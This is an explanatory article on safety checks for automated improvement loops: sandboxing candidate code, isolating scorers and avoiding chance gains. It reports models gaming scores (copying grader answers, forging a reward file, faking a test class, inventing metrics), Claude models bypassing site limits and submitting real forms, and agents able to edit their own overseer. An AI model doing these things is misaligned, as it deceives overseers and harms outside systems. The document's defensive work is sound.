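# Safety checks in automated loops that search for better code and models

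## How automated improvement loops work and where they fail

An automated improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to software, tests each change and keeps the ones that score well, without a person deciding each step. In most current loops, a large language model writes the changes, often as a coding agent, which is a model with tools to read, edit and run files. The approach works wherever a computer can score the result, for instance by timing a program or counting the images a classifier labels correctly. It has produced new mathematics and faster computer systems. It also runs hundreds or thousands of programs that nobody has read, and relies on the score to separate the good ones from the bad.

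Builders of these loops add checks to guard against failures. They run the code in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and resources the code can use. They also check whether test answers have leaked into the training data, verify that high-scoring solutions really do the task, and require a minimum amount of evidence before accepting a change. Where each check belongs depends on what one stage of the loop passes to the next.

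### One cycle, stage by stage

Suppose a coding agent has to improve a script that trains an image classifier to sort photographs into ten classes. The current classifier gets 86.2% right on the search set, which is 1,000 labelled images held out from training and used to guide the loop. The agent edits the script, a machine runs the new version to train a new classifier, and separate code computes that classifier's accuracy on the search set. If the accuracy is above 86.2%, the new script becomes the starting point for the next edit.

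*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Google DeepMind's system of that name with almost the same task. The sample program has an accuracy of 86.2%. In the sample reply, the language model increases the network from three blocks of layers to six and replaces the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's weights, with one that also penalizes large weights.

The cycle has seven stages.

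1. Choose a parent. The loop draws a script from the archive, the store of kept versions. The script and its score, often with a few other past scripts, go to the proposer, which is the model or agent that writes changes.
2. Propose. The proposer returns an edit. Applied to the parent, the edit yields a candidate, one proposed program awaiting a decision.
3. Run. A machine executes the candidate, which here means training the classifier. The candidate gets the training data, some computing time and whatever else the machine exposes to it. It hands over predictions for the search images.
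4. Score. The scorer, the code and data that turn a candidate's output into a score, compares the predictions with the true labels. An accuracy figure comes out, sometimes with logs and error messages.
5. Select. An acceptance rule compares the figure with that of the incumbent, the current accepted version, and gives a yes or a no.
6. Record. The loop writes the candidate's code and score into the archive, often with a summary of what the proposer tried.
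7. Pass on. That record goes into the material for the next round. A number that began as a measurement now steers what the proposer writes.

Real systems divide the cycle into different steps but keep the same order. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the pipeline shared by AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitation OpenEvolve as five steps that repeat hundreds to thousands of times. The control loop that Novikov and colleagues print has six lines of code and no explicit accept-or-reject step. Results go into a database, and selection happens when the database supplies the next parent. At the other extreme, the loop keeps only one version. In the simple form described in *Rehearse* (2026), each proposed edit gets a complete training run, and the loop keeps it only if the score is better than before.

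### What a loop may edit

Some loops edit a single program that solves one problem. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines at a time. It beat the best known results on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It needed millions of samples from small language models. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Its main result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*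 (2026), by May 2026 the company was regularly using it in designing its next AI chips.

The person who sets up AlphaEvolve marks the editable blocks with comments in the code. Everything else stays fixed, including the function that computes the score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a mathematical problem, calls this separation crucial and adds that AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever objective the fixed part measures. Keeping the scoring function fixed protects its code from edits but doesn't help if the function measures the wrong thing.

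Other loops edit a machine-learning pipeline, as in the classifier example. A common test for such agents is OpenAI's MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The best-known recent pattern comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gets a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, in Karpathy's case a language-model training script of about 630 lines, and runs hundreds of experiments unattended. Each experiment has a short time limit, for example five minutes on one graphics processor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the pattern's success partly to an unambiguous score, since the loss on held-out data either fell or did not. However, a small fall in the measured loss might not recur in a second run.

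Pipelines often have to meet several requirements at once. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives the examples of an edit that improves quality but breaks a size limit and one that saves time but misses an accuracy threshold. The paper's loop fed crashes and missed limits back to the proposer along with the scores, and it improved all three starting recipes with no human intervention during the search.

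The most ambitious loops edit the agent itself. They usually leave the language model's weights alone and change the harness, which is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and control flow). Three systems show how this approach developed.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a loop in which the best agent so far writes the next one. SICA ranks agents by a combination of benchmark score, cost and speed. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the agent went from solving 17% to 53% of 50 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues that people have checked for solvability.

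*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified over 80 iterations, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages. The system archives any new agent that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score, and every archived agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent. A variant that kept only the latest working agent did worse. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents, so a stricter rule that admitted only immediate gains would have discarded agents that led to the best one.

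The HyperAgents system (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Hyperagents*, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. On a test of predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, its median score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.750). The starting score exaggerates the gain because the initial agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning the format. On Polyglot, where the initial agent did not have this problem, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267. In the main experiments, the agent could not change how parents were chosen or the evaluation procedure.

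In loops that modify agents, unlike the others, the score has to indicate how well the agent will make future edits. A matrix algorithm is finished once it passes its test, but a modified agent that solves more exercises also goes on to write later edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at the exercises is also better at modifying itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), similarly says that a passing test supports only the program being tested, and that the claim that an agent has improved needs evidence from later tasks. By that standard, AlphaEvolve's search over algorithms is not self-improvement.

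### Four failures

A candidate training script can cause harm outside the loop because it is ordinary code. It can delete another experiment's files during a careless clean-up, download a malicious package, or occupy a graphics processor for days, and these harms may not affect the accuracy figure. Parallel agents on a shared filesystem can also overwrite each other's work, a problem that Ishibashi and colleagues had to solve before they could run four at once.

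A corrupted score no longer measures the task. Evaluation hacking is the general name for raising a score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. For example, if the scorer reads the accuracy from a log that the training script writes, the script can get a perfect score by printing "100%". Scorer tampering is a type of evaluation hacking in which the candidate changes the code, data or records that produce the score. Ishibashi and colleagues asked their loop to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. Good solutions have a sum of about 2.636. With no check for hacks, runs with the stronger of their two models recorded scores above ten billion. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its own metric in one experiment.

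Data leakage makes a score misleading even when the scorer works as intended. It occurs when information from data meant for evaluation reaches the candidate or its training. In the classifier example, a script that loads every image in a folder might also train on the search images. The classifier then recognizes pictures it has already seen, and its accuracy on new photographs is lower than the score suggests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a flaw in how HyperAgents set up its Polyglot tasks that made this kind of leakage possible. The system's developers confirmed the flaw, but it is unclear whether the models in the original experiments ever exploited it.

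Each score also leaks a little information about the search set. A proposer that sees the result of every attempt can settle on edits that suit the particular 1,000 images in that set, even if no file is moved. This is called adaptive overfitting. *MAGNET* (2026) acknowledges the risk in its loop, which uses one evaluation set to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop.

The last failure is false acceptance, in which the loop accepts a chance gain as a real one. A classifier's accuracy depends on its random starting weights and on which images are in the search set, and agents give different answers on different attempts. Over SICA's last seven iterations, the share of the 50 SWE-bench tasks solved was 47%, 46%, 44%, 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error of each figure is about 7 percentage points. The fall to 27% is probably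 too large for luck alone. The differences among the other six could easily be due to luck, but a rule that promotes the highest number would still treat 53% as progress over 47%.

### Why repetition makes the failures worse

All four failures occasionally occur when a researcher tries a single change, but they are more common in a loop. Three of the four also raise the score, so the loop selects for them.

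The effect is easiest to calculate when every gain is due to chance. Suppose the agent writes 100 scripts, all with the incumbent's true accuracy of 86.2%. On 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.862 × 0.138 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. If the 100 scores varied independently, the highest would be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, close to 89%. Testing a single script would show no gain on average. Real candidates are tested on the same images, so their errors overlap and the bias is smaller, but it is always upward. The bias also affects later comparisons. If the incumbent has a lucky 89% on record, the loop will usually reject a script whose true accuracy is 88%.

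The same filter favors hacks and leaks, because it rejects candidates with bugs that lower the score and keeps those with bugs that raise it. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If one edit in 200 accidentally let search images into training, a loop of 200 independent edits would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such script, and that script would rank near the top.

The risk of harm outside the loop also grows with each program that runs unread, since any of them could cause an accident. Selection favours such harm only when reaching outside the loop improves a program's score, for example because the program finds the answers online.

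Programs kept because of a scoring error then become parents of new candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues ran their search in five separate populations of at most five programs each, and 70% of the draws for a parent came from the top fifth by score, which in a population of five is a single program. A candidate with a false score of ten billion would stay in that top position permanently, since no correctly scored packing could overtake it. It could also spread, because the loop periodically copied top scorers into neighbouring populations.

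Contamination did not ruin the search in this case. After the researchers removed the impossible scores, the stronger model's unchecked runs still contained valid packings scoring 2.63599, equal to the best result with the hack check on. This evidence comes from two runs per setting on one geometric problem, where an impossible score is obvious. A classifier with a leak might score 91%, and the leak could not be detected from that score alone.

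### Where checks can go

In *TDAD* (2026), an agent improves a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing features. Each change must first pass unit tests. The scoring script is read-only, and a checksum reveals any alteration. If a change lowers the score, the loop returns to the best saved version. Over 15 iterations, the loop accepted four changes, and the share of issues solved rose from 12% to 60%. These checks work well against broken code and tampering with the scorer, but they offer little protection against lucky scores. Each evaluation used only 5 to 25 tasks, so a single task moved the score by 4 to 20 percentage points.

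*Veritas* (2026) uses stricter checks against lucky results. Its partly automated loop improves software that judges whether agents have completed their tasks, and measures how often those judgments agree with official labels. The loop adopts an edit for a single benchmark only if the change in agreement is larger than that benchmark's usual noise, a second run also shows improvement, and the pooled p-value is below 0.05. Every promising edit therefore needs at least one more evaluation, which lowers throughput, the number of candidates a loop fully processes in a given time or budget.

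The table shows the stage at which each failure enters and the checks a builder could add there. In the last row, "lineage" means a candidate's chain of ancestors.

| Stage | Failure that can enter | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a parent | A false or lucky score attracts most of the later edits | Score parents again; bar suspect versions from the draw |
| Propose | The agent reads evaluation answers or edits the scorer | Expose only the editable files; inspect the edit before running it |
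| Run | Harm outside the loop; training on held-out data | Sandbox with limits on files, network and time; keep evaluation labels outside it |
| Score | Evaluation hacking and scorer tampering | Read-only scorer in a separate environment; independent verification of high scores |
| Select | Chance gains; adaptive overfitting | Margin above the noise and a repeat run; separate held-out data for the final choice |
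| Record | A candidate alters stored scores or history | Write access for the loop's controller only; store code, data version and score together |
| Pass on | Later versions inherit errors; detailed feedback reveals the search set | Audit and roll back a lineage; return less detailed scores |

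## Running proposed code in a sandbox

Nobody has read the classifier's training script, and the agent that wrote it may have run dozens of other commands while writing it. A sandbox limits what the script and those commands can access. The builder has to choose the limits, how to enforce them, and which parts of the loop to run inside the sandbox.

### What to limit

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two sandbox boundaries. The boundary with the host machine protects the host's files and programs. The boundary with all other machines prevents data leaks and protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox can secure one boundary much better than the other. For example, code that cannot touch the host's files can still upload a dataset or attack a website if it has an open internet connection.

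The training script only needs to read the training images, use one graphics processor and write to one output folder. It doesn't need a network connection, a password or an access key, and the sandbox can hide the rest of the disk. A cap on the number of processes stops a script that keeps launching copies of itself. When time runs out, the sandbox has to end every process the script started, including background jobs.

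Memory limits are harder to set. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents on software tasks with no limits, and peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB depending on the task. In the most extreme case, the average was 264 MB and the peak was 4,060 MB. Such peaks lasted only a second or two, but a limit near the average would have killed that agent mid-task. If every agent gets enough memory for its peak, most of the memory sits idle, and a machine with 128 GB holds only 32 to 64 agents. An improvement loop with too tight a limit would also record a good candidate as a failure because it briefly needed more memory.

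Even a perfect sandbox does not ensure that a score is valid, because a script can fake its accuracy or train on search images left in its data folder without breaking any of the sandbox's limits.

### Kinds of isolation and their cost

Giving each candidate its own working directory adds almost no overhead and stops parallel agents from overwriting each other's files, the problem Ishibashi and colleagues had. This works only if no program writes outside its own directory. Python virtual environments, which give each project its own set of packages, are not much safer. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that they do not protect files elsewhere on the disk, and that an installation that fails halfway can break the environment.

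Stronger methods restrict a program's access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs request these resources through system calls. A system-call filter blocks the calls that a policy forbids. A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. Google's gVisor adds a second kernel that handles a container's system calls before anything reaches the machine's own. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine.

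The difference between an ordinary container and a microVM matters most when the host's kernel has a security flaw. Code in an ordinary container can attack that kernel directly, whereas code in a microVM would first have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine, as Prasakis explains.

The start-up times below come from two tests on different computers. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) timed its own filter against Docker, a container system, on a six-core workstation. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which introduces Edera, a competing virtual-machine system, timed Docker, gVisor and two microVM systems on an eight-core server that already held the software they needed.

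| Method | What it separates | What stays shared | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate working directory | Files, if every program keeps to its folder | Everything the user's account can reach | Time to copy the files |
| System-call filter (Sandlock) | Chosen files and network addresses; caps on processes and memory | The host's kernel | About 0.005 s |
| Container (Docker) | Files, processes and network | The host's kernel | 0.57 s |
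| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most contact with the kernel | The host's kernel, less directly | 0.68 s |
| Virtual machine (Kata Containers; Firecracker) | A whole operating system, including its kernel | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines | 1.9 s; 2.4 s |

These figures are only a rough guide. Docker took about a quarter of a second in Wang and Zheng's test, less than half as long as in the other test. The Firecracker figure covers everything up to a working container, while figures published elsewhere often include only the virtual machine's boot time.

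How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. On a database test with heavy network traffic, Wang and Zheng found no measurable slowdown from their filter, while Docker reached about 76% of normal throughput. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier measurements, reports that containers often run plain computation at close to full speed because their programs use the host's kernel directly. gVisor slows a program more when it reads many files. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 20–40% to sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection. The agents there spent most of their time waiting for a language model, so neither delay mattered. A script that reads a large set of images from disk on every pass could be noticeably slower. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface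 Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) points out that gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs that run in Docker fail in it.

Shared kernels can also affect scores. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program alongside a growing number of others that put heavy load on memory. In ordinary containers, the program slowed down as more were added, because they all waited for the same lock inside the kernel. Firecracker microVMs were slower just after start-up but then kept a steady speed. If a loop rewards fast programs and runs several candidates side by side in containers, the other candidates can slow one down and lower its score.

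In many loops, preparing the software takes longer than isolating it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had no copy of the container's image, the bundle of files from which it starts. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the part of the image that held those packages. Restoring a snapshot of memory taken after a package had loaded made the sandbox ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Images for coding agents are large, averaging 3.5 GB in tests by Zheng and colleagues. In those tests, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time, even without counting downloads.

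Over 1,000 candidates, a start-up time of 2.4 seconds adds 40 minutes of machine time, while 17.4 seconds adds almost five hours. If each candidate trains for five minutes, the 2.4-second start-up adds less than 1% to the run. A loop that trains models can therefore start a virtual machine for every candidate with little delay, provided the image is already on the machine. For an agent that runs a short command every few seconds, start-up would take a much larger share of the time, so a filter such as Sandlock suits it better. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not guard against flaws in the kernel itself, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

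### Where to put the boundary

Suppose the training script runs in a well-made container with no network, but the coding agent that writes it has a shell on the researcher's own machine and can run any command there. When the agent tests the script before submitting its edit, the test runs outside the container, with access to all of the researcher's files. A careless clean-up command in the script could delete those files before the official run begins.

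The agent could also open the folder of search labels while looking for a bug in the data loading, and copy some of them into the script as a test case. The script would then contain those answers before it ran, so its score would be wrong even though the container enforced its limits on files and network access.

A proposer with shell access needs its own sandbox, which should have different permissions from the candidate script's. The proposer must edit the script, call a language model, and perhaps read documentation, while the script needs the graphics processor and the full training set. The loop's controller stays outside both sandboxes and takes the edit from the proposer's sandbox and the predictions from the script's. A proposer that only returns text, such as a language model that receives a script and replies with an edit, cannot run anything itself, so sandboxing the script may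 be enough.

In loops that improve agents, the same code is first tested as a candidate and later runs as the proposer. If the builder sandboxes it only during testing, it runs without a sandbox when it writes its successor.

A third sandbox can surround the whole loop, such as a separate machine with its own accounts and a fixed budget. It limits the damage if one of the inner sandboxes has a fault. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity evaluations on infrastructure of this kind, with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data. But an outer boundary does not separate the agent from the scorer or the archive, because they are all inside it.

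### Precautions in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA's agent can execute shell commands, so its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* reproduces, tell users always to run it in the Docker container that comes with the code. The instructions claim only that this provides "some isolation from your host machine". The user's keys for paid language models go into the same container, so any code running there could read a key and spend money with it, or send it elsewhere if the network allowed. A safer design keeps the key outside the sandbox, in a small relay program that adds it to each approved request and stops when the budget runs out.

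Robeyns and colleagues capped the cost of each benchmark problem at $10 and cancelled the agent after 300 seconds. A cap per problem still allows a large total. Two of the benchmarks had 100 problems in total, and the loop tested 16 versions of the agent, so those two alone could have cost $16,000 without any problem exceeding its cap.

The time limit also affected which agents the loop selected. An agent that ran out of time on a problem lost half of its combined ranking score for that problem. Robeyns and colleagues say that the short limit may have lowered the early scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. Some of SICA's gain on SWE-bench may therefore come from agents finishing in time rather than solving harder problems.

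SICA uses a second language model to supervise the agent, checking its activity every 30 seconds by default. This overseer can send the agent a message if it is stuck or has drifted from its task, and can cancel the agent's run in serious cases. People can also follow every step on a web page. However, the agent could edit the overseer along with the rest of its code. In the main run it mostly changed tools for editing and searching code, but the design did not guarantee this. Keeping the overseer outside the editable code would avoid the problem.

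The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also start with a shell. Zhang and colleagues sandboxed the agents both when they worked on benchmark tasks and when they modified themselves. Each run had a strict time limit and restricted network access, and the agents could not change the host. They also could not edit the program that chose parent agents and maintained the archive. The researchers monitored the agents' performance and code changes, kept a full record so that they could return to earlier versions, and did not use the resulting agents in real software development.

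They found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour, but the project's public code includes a warning that model-written programs may behave destructively because the model lacks ability or alignment. The agents that gamed the system's metric in one experiment also ran in sandboxes, but the sandboxes did not correct their scores.

One run on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, which was slow enough for human review to be realistic. A reviewer could not keep up with a loop that tries thousands of programs, so the builder of such a loop has to rely more on limits that the machine enforces.

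### Internet access

Internet access is the hardest of these limits to set because agents often discover what they need only as they work. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Without a connection, an agent can waste an entire attempt because one package is missing. Documentation and research papers are also useful, and SICA has an optional tool for reading them online.

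SWE-bench tasks come from open-source projects, so the accepted fix for an issue is often public, and an agent with internet access can look it up. A loop that rewards solved issues would favour an agent that does this, even if the agent had become no better at programming.

The agent can also act on other people's systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On July 23 Anthropic began the review that uncovered the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

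Anthropic then published a wider review on October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its cases show what capable agents do with live access and a task to finish, though they did not come from improvement loops. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model exploited a flaw on a university's server to complete a calculation after the public tool there returned an error. Others accessed public data that normally costs money. An unreleased model submitted a real government form when it no longer had its practice copy open.

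Written instructions did not reliably prevent unwanted form submissions. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, the same model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the submission more than ten weeks later.

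Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. In a test, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the tools may not stop a different workaround.

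A builder can limit a program's network access to a list of approved addresses instead of allowing all or none. Wang and Zheng call network access "essential but dangerous" and consider such a list necessary but insufficient, because an attacker can also use an approved address. Sandlock can also check the type of request a program makes and the page it requests. A rule that allows downloads from a package site but refuses submissions would have stopped a program from submitting an ordinary web form there. For encrypted traffic, which is most of the web, these checks work only if the program accepts a security certificate that the sandbox supplies.

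Alternatively, the sandbox can open the network while the agent installs packages, then close it before the generated code runs. In the classifier example, the builder could also locally store the packages and papers the agent is likely to need, so that the agent needs access to only a few approved sites and the training script needs none.

A closed network can also fail. In a case Prasakis cites, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Mistakes in setting up the sandbox may be a more common problem. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a review of evaluations that used the company's sandbox software. The reviewers found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary, but they did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to the compromise of an outside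 system.

Testing the sandbox's limits from inside can catch such mistakes. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including attempts to read a forbidden file, connect to an unapproved address and start too many processes, and the sandbox enforced its policy each time. A loop can run similar checks whenever it starts, and stop if a forbidden action succeeds. In the classifier example, one check should try to open the file of search labels, because an agent that can read that file can find the answers without internet access.

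## Keeping the scorer out of the candidate's reach

Besides the search labels, the loop has to protect the code that computes the accuracy, the file that stores it and the predictions it is computed from. If the training script, or the agent that wrote it, can tamper with any of these, a reported accuracy of 95% may have nothing to do with how well the classifier works.

### Four ways to fake a score

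Many loops keep the evaluation script in the same folder as the training script so that the agent can test its work. The agent can then change one line of the evaluation script to make it return 0.99 for any classifier. The agent can also replace something the script depends on without editing the script itself. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, describes such an attack on one of its scorers. The submitted code included a fake version of the class that runs the tests, and the fake reported every test as passing.

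Overwriting the result is even easier. In another of their attacks, a background process replaced the contents of the reward file with a 1, and the submission passed.

A candidate that can read the expected answers can copy them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave models multi-step data and programming tasks with shortcuts available. One task was to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes roughly eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them into its output in two calls.

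The loop may also accept the candidate's reported results without checking them. Thaman asked DeepSeek-R1-Zero to train a model and report its precision and recall. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented figures. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

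The 13 models in Thaman's tests took such shortcuts in between 0% and 13.9% of runs. Tightening the environment, for example by removing the grader's folder from the agent's view, cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative fall of 87.7%), and the models completed as many tasks as before. With the folder gone, o3 solved the log task without a shortcut.

Agents may also hack the scorer more often when they can read it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 hacked its evaluation more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench task set as on the HCAST task set. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. METR adds that RE-Bench's tasks may be harder and that the software around the model was different, so visibility may not explain the whole gap.

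Asking a model not to cheat is a poor substitute for blocking its access to the scorer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) lists hacking rates under different prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat and 70% with a request not to "reward hack". It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

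### From submitted code to recorded score

A safer loop takes the candidate's work and does everything else itself. For the classifier, this takes five steps.

1. Submit an artifact. The agent hands over the edited training script. The loop's controller copies that one file out of the agent's sandbox and ignores everything else there, including any accuracy figure the agent reports.
2. Rebuild it in a clean environment. The controller starts a fresh container from its own image, adds the script and the data, and trains the classifier from the beginning. Cached files, altered packages and background processes stay behind in the agent's sandbox.
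3. Run it as an unprivileged user. The account that runs the script can read the training data and the search images and write to one output folder. It can't open the search labels, the scoring code or the stored results.
4. Score it with untouched external code. When the script finishes, the controller ends all of its processes and copies its 1,000 predictions to another container, which holds the labels and the scoring code. That code reads the predictions as plain numbers and runs nothing that the candidate wrote.
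5. Write the result where the candidate cannot. The controller stores the figure in its own database and sends the agent a copy.

Step 2 requires a full training run. The builder can avoid a second one by limiting the agent to short trial runs while it edits and letting only the controller do the full run.

A lighter option is to leave the scorer where it is and check it for edits, as TDAD does with its checksum. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for evaluation hacking in programming tasks, detects edited test files as one of its three measures and found explicit hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. But a checksum on the scoring file would miss the fake test class, because that attack left the file intact.

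*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each kind of isolation achieves alone, by working out which of 419 exploits from past agent runs on 178 tasks each measure would have made impossible. Running the scorer in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure. It would have protected 82–95% of the affected tasks from each of four kinds of attack: reading protected information, changing what the scorer controls, bringing in undeclared material, and supplying the score from an untrusted source. Running the agent as an unprivileged user would have stopped roughly half of the first two kinds, and making the task files read-only would have stopped a third of the attacks on what the scorer controls.

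Blocking the network removed only 2% of these exploits because nearly all of them were local, and resource limits removed none. Both measures still help prevent harm outside the loop, which is the main purpose of sandboxes. The estimates assume that an agent doesn't try a new exploit when one is blocked, so the real benefit of any single measure is probably smaller.

Zheng and colleagues found in BenchShield that two kinds of flaw survived every measure they examined: scorers that treat a failure as a pass, and scorers whose criteria are too weak. If the classifier's scorer divides the number of correct predictions by the number it receives, a script could return predictions only for the 300 images with the highest confidence and score 97% without breaking any of the five steps. The scorer should give zero unless it receives exactly 1,000 predictions. NIST, the US standards agency, asks that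 scoring functions capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion, and isolation helps only with resisting subversion.

The submitted artifact can also contain an attack. In one BenchShield case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The agent's source file contained a setting that switched off part of the checking, followed by an invalid proof. An isolated scorer rebuilt the project from scratch, applied the setting and gave the proof full marks. Other scorers loaded submitted files in a format that can run code when opened, such as Python's pickle format. Submitting a plain list of predictions instead of a pickled model avoids this problem.

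### Two locks tested separately

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested both scorer tampering and data leakage in machine-learning tasks similar to the classifier example. The agents had to improve a model that predicts credit risk from a table, an image classifier for CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes), and a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents used two small language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion).

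Each run started in a new folder with its own copy of the code and data. The agent proposed edits, and the test system applied them, ran the training and evaluation scripts, and logged which files they opened. It also compared the reported score with one from a reference program.

Atinafu and Cohen ran every experiment under four sets of rules. In the first, open setting, the agent could edit the evaluation script, and the training script could read the test data. In the second, the agent could still edit the evaluation script, but the official score came from an untouched copy outside the folder. In the third, the system blocked any attempt to read test data during training but left the evaluation script editable. The fourth combined both protections.

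They first ran scripted attacks, which always tried to tamper with the scorer and to read the test data. For each language model and setting there were 120 runs, 40 per task. The results were the same for both models:

| Setting | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Unscripted runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No locks | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
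| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other. The external scorer doesn't stop a classifier from training on the test answers, because it only computes the resulting accuracy correctly. The ban on reading test data doesn't stop a script from simply printing 99% as its accuracy. With both locks, no attack succeeded in any of the 120 runs per model. But these runs repeated fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well the locks would stop unscripted ones.

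In the benign controls, the agent made no edits, and the detectors raised no false alarms in any setting. Without locks, however, the reported and reference scores disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive. A rule that treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly rejected 3–6% of the runs without locks.

The last column of the table comes from two "natural" agents. The researchers asked them to improve the metric and did not suggest any attack, with 240 runs per language model and setting. The agents tried to tamper with the scorer in 50% of runs, and the file log recorded no attempt to read test data.

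The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often a current agent would tamper with its scorer. It pools two agents with equal numbers of runs and is exactly one half for both language models. One agent that edited the evaluation script every time and another that never did would produce the same figure, and Atinafu and Cohen give no separate rates that would rule this out. They also counted any patch to the evaluation script as an attempt, which would include a bug fix or a reworded message. At least some of the edits were harmful, since reported scores rose well above the reference scores when the script was unlocked. The much more capable models in Thaman's tests had far lower rates.

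Some leakage attempts may also have gone undetected. The file log worked from inside the Python process and could miss a file that the script opened by launching another program. The block on test data relied on the same mechanism, so it may share this gap. Atinafu and Cohen suggest having the operating system enforce the block as a next step. In the classifier example, file permissions would work, or the builder could keep the search labels in a separate container.

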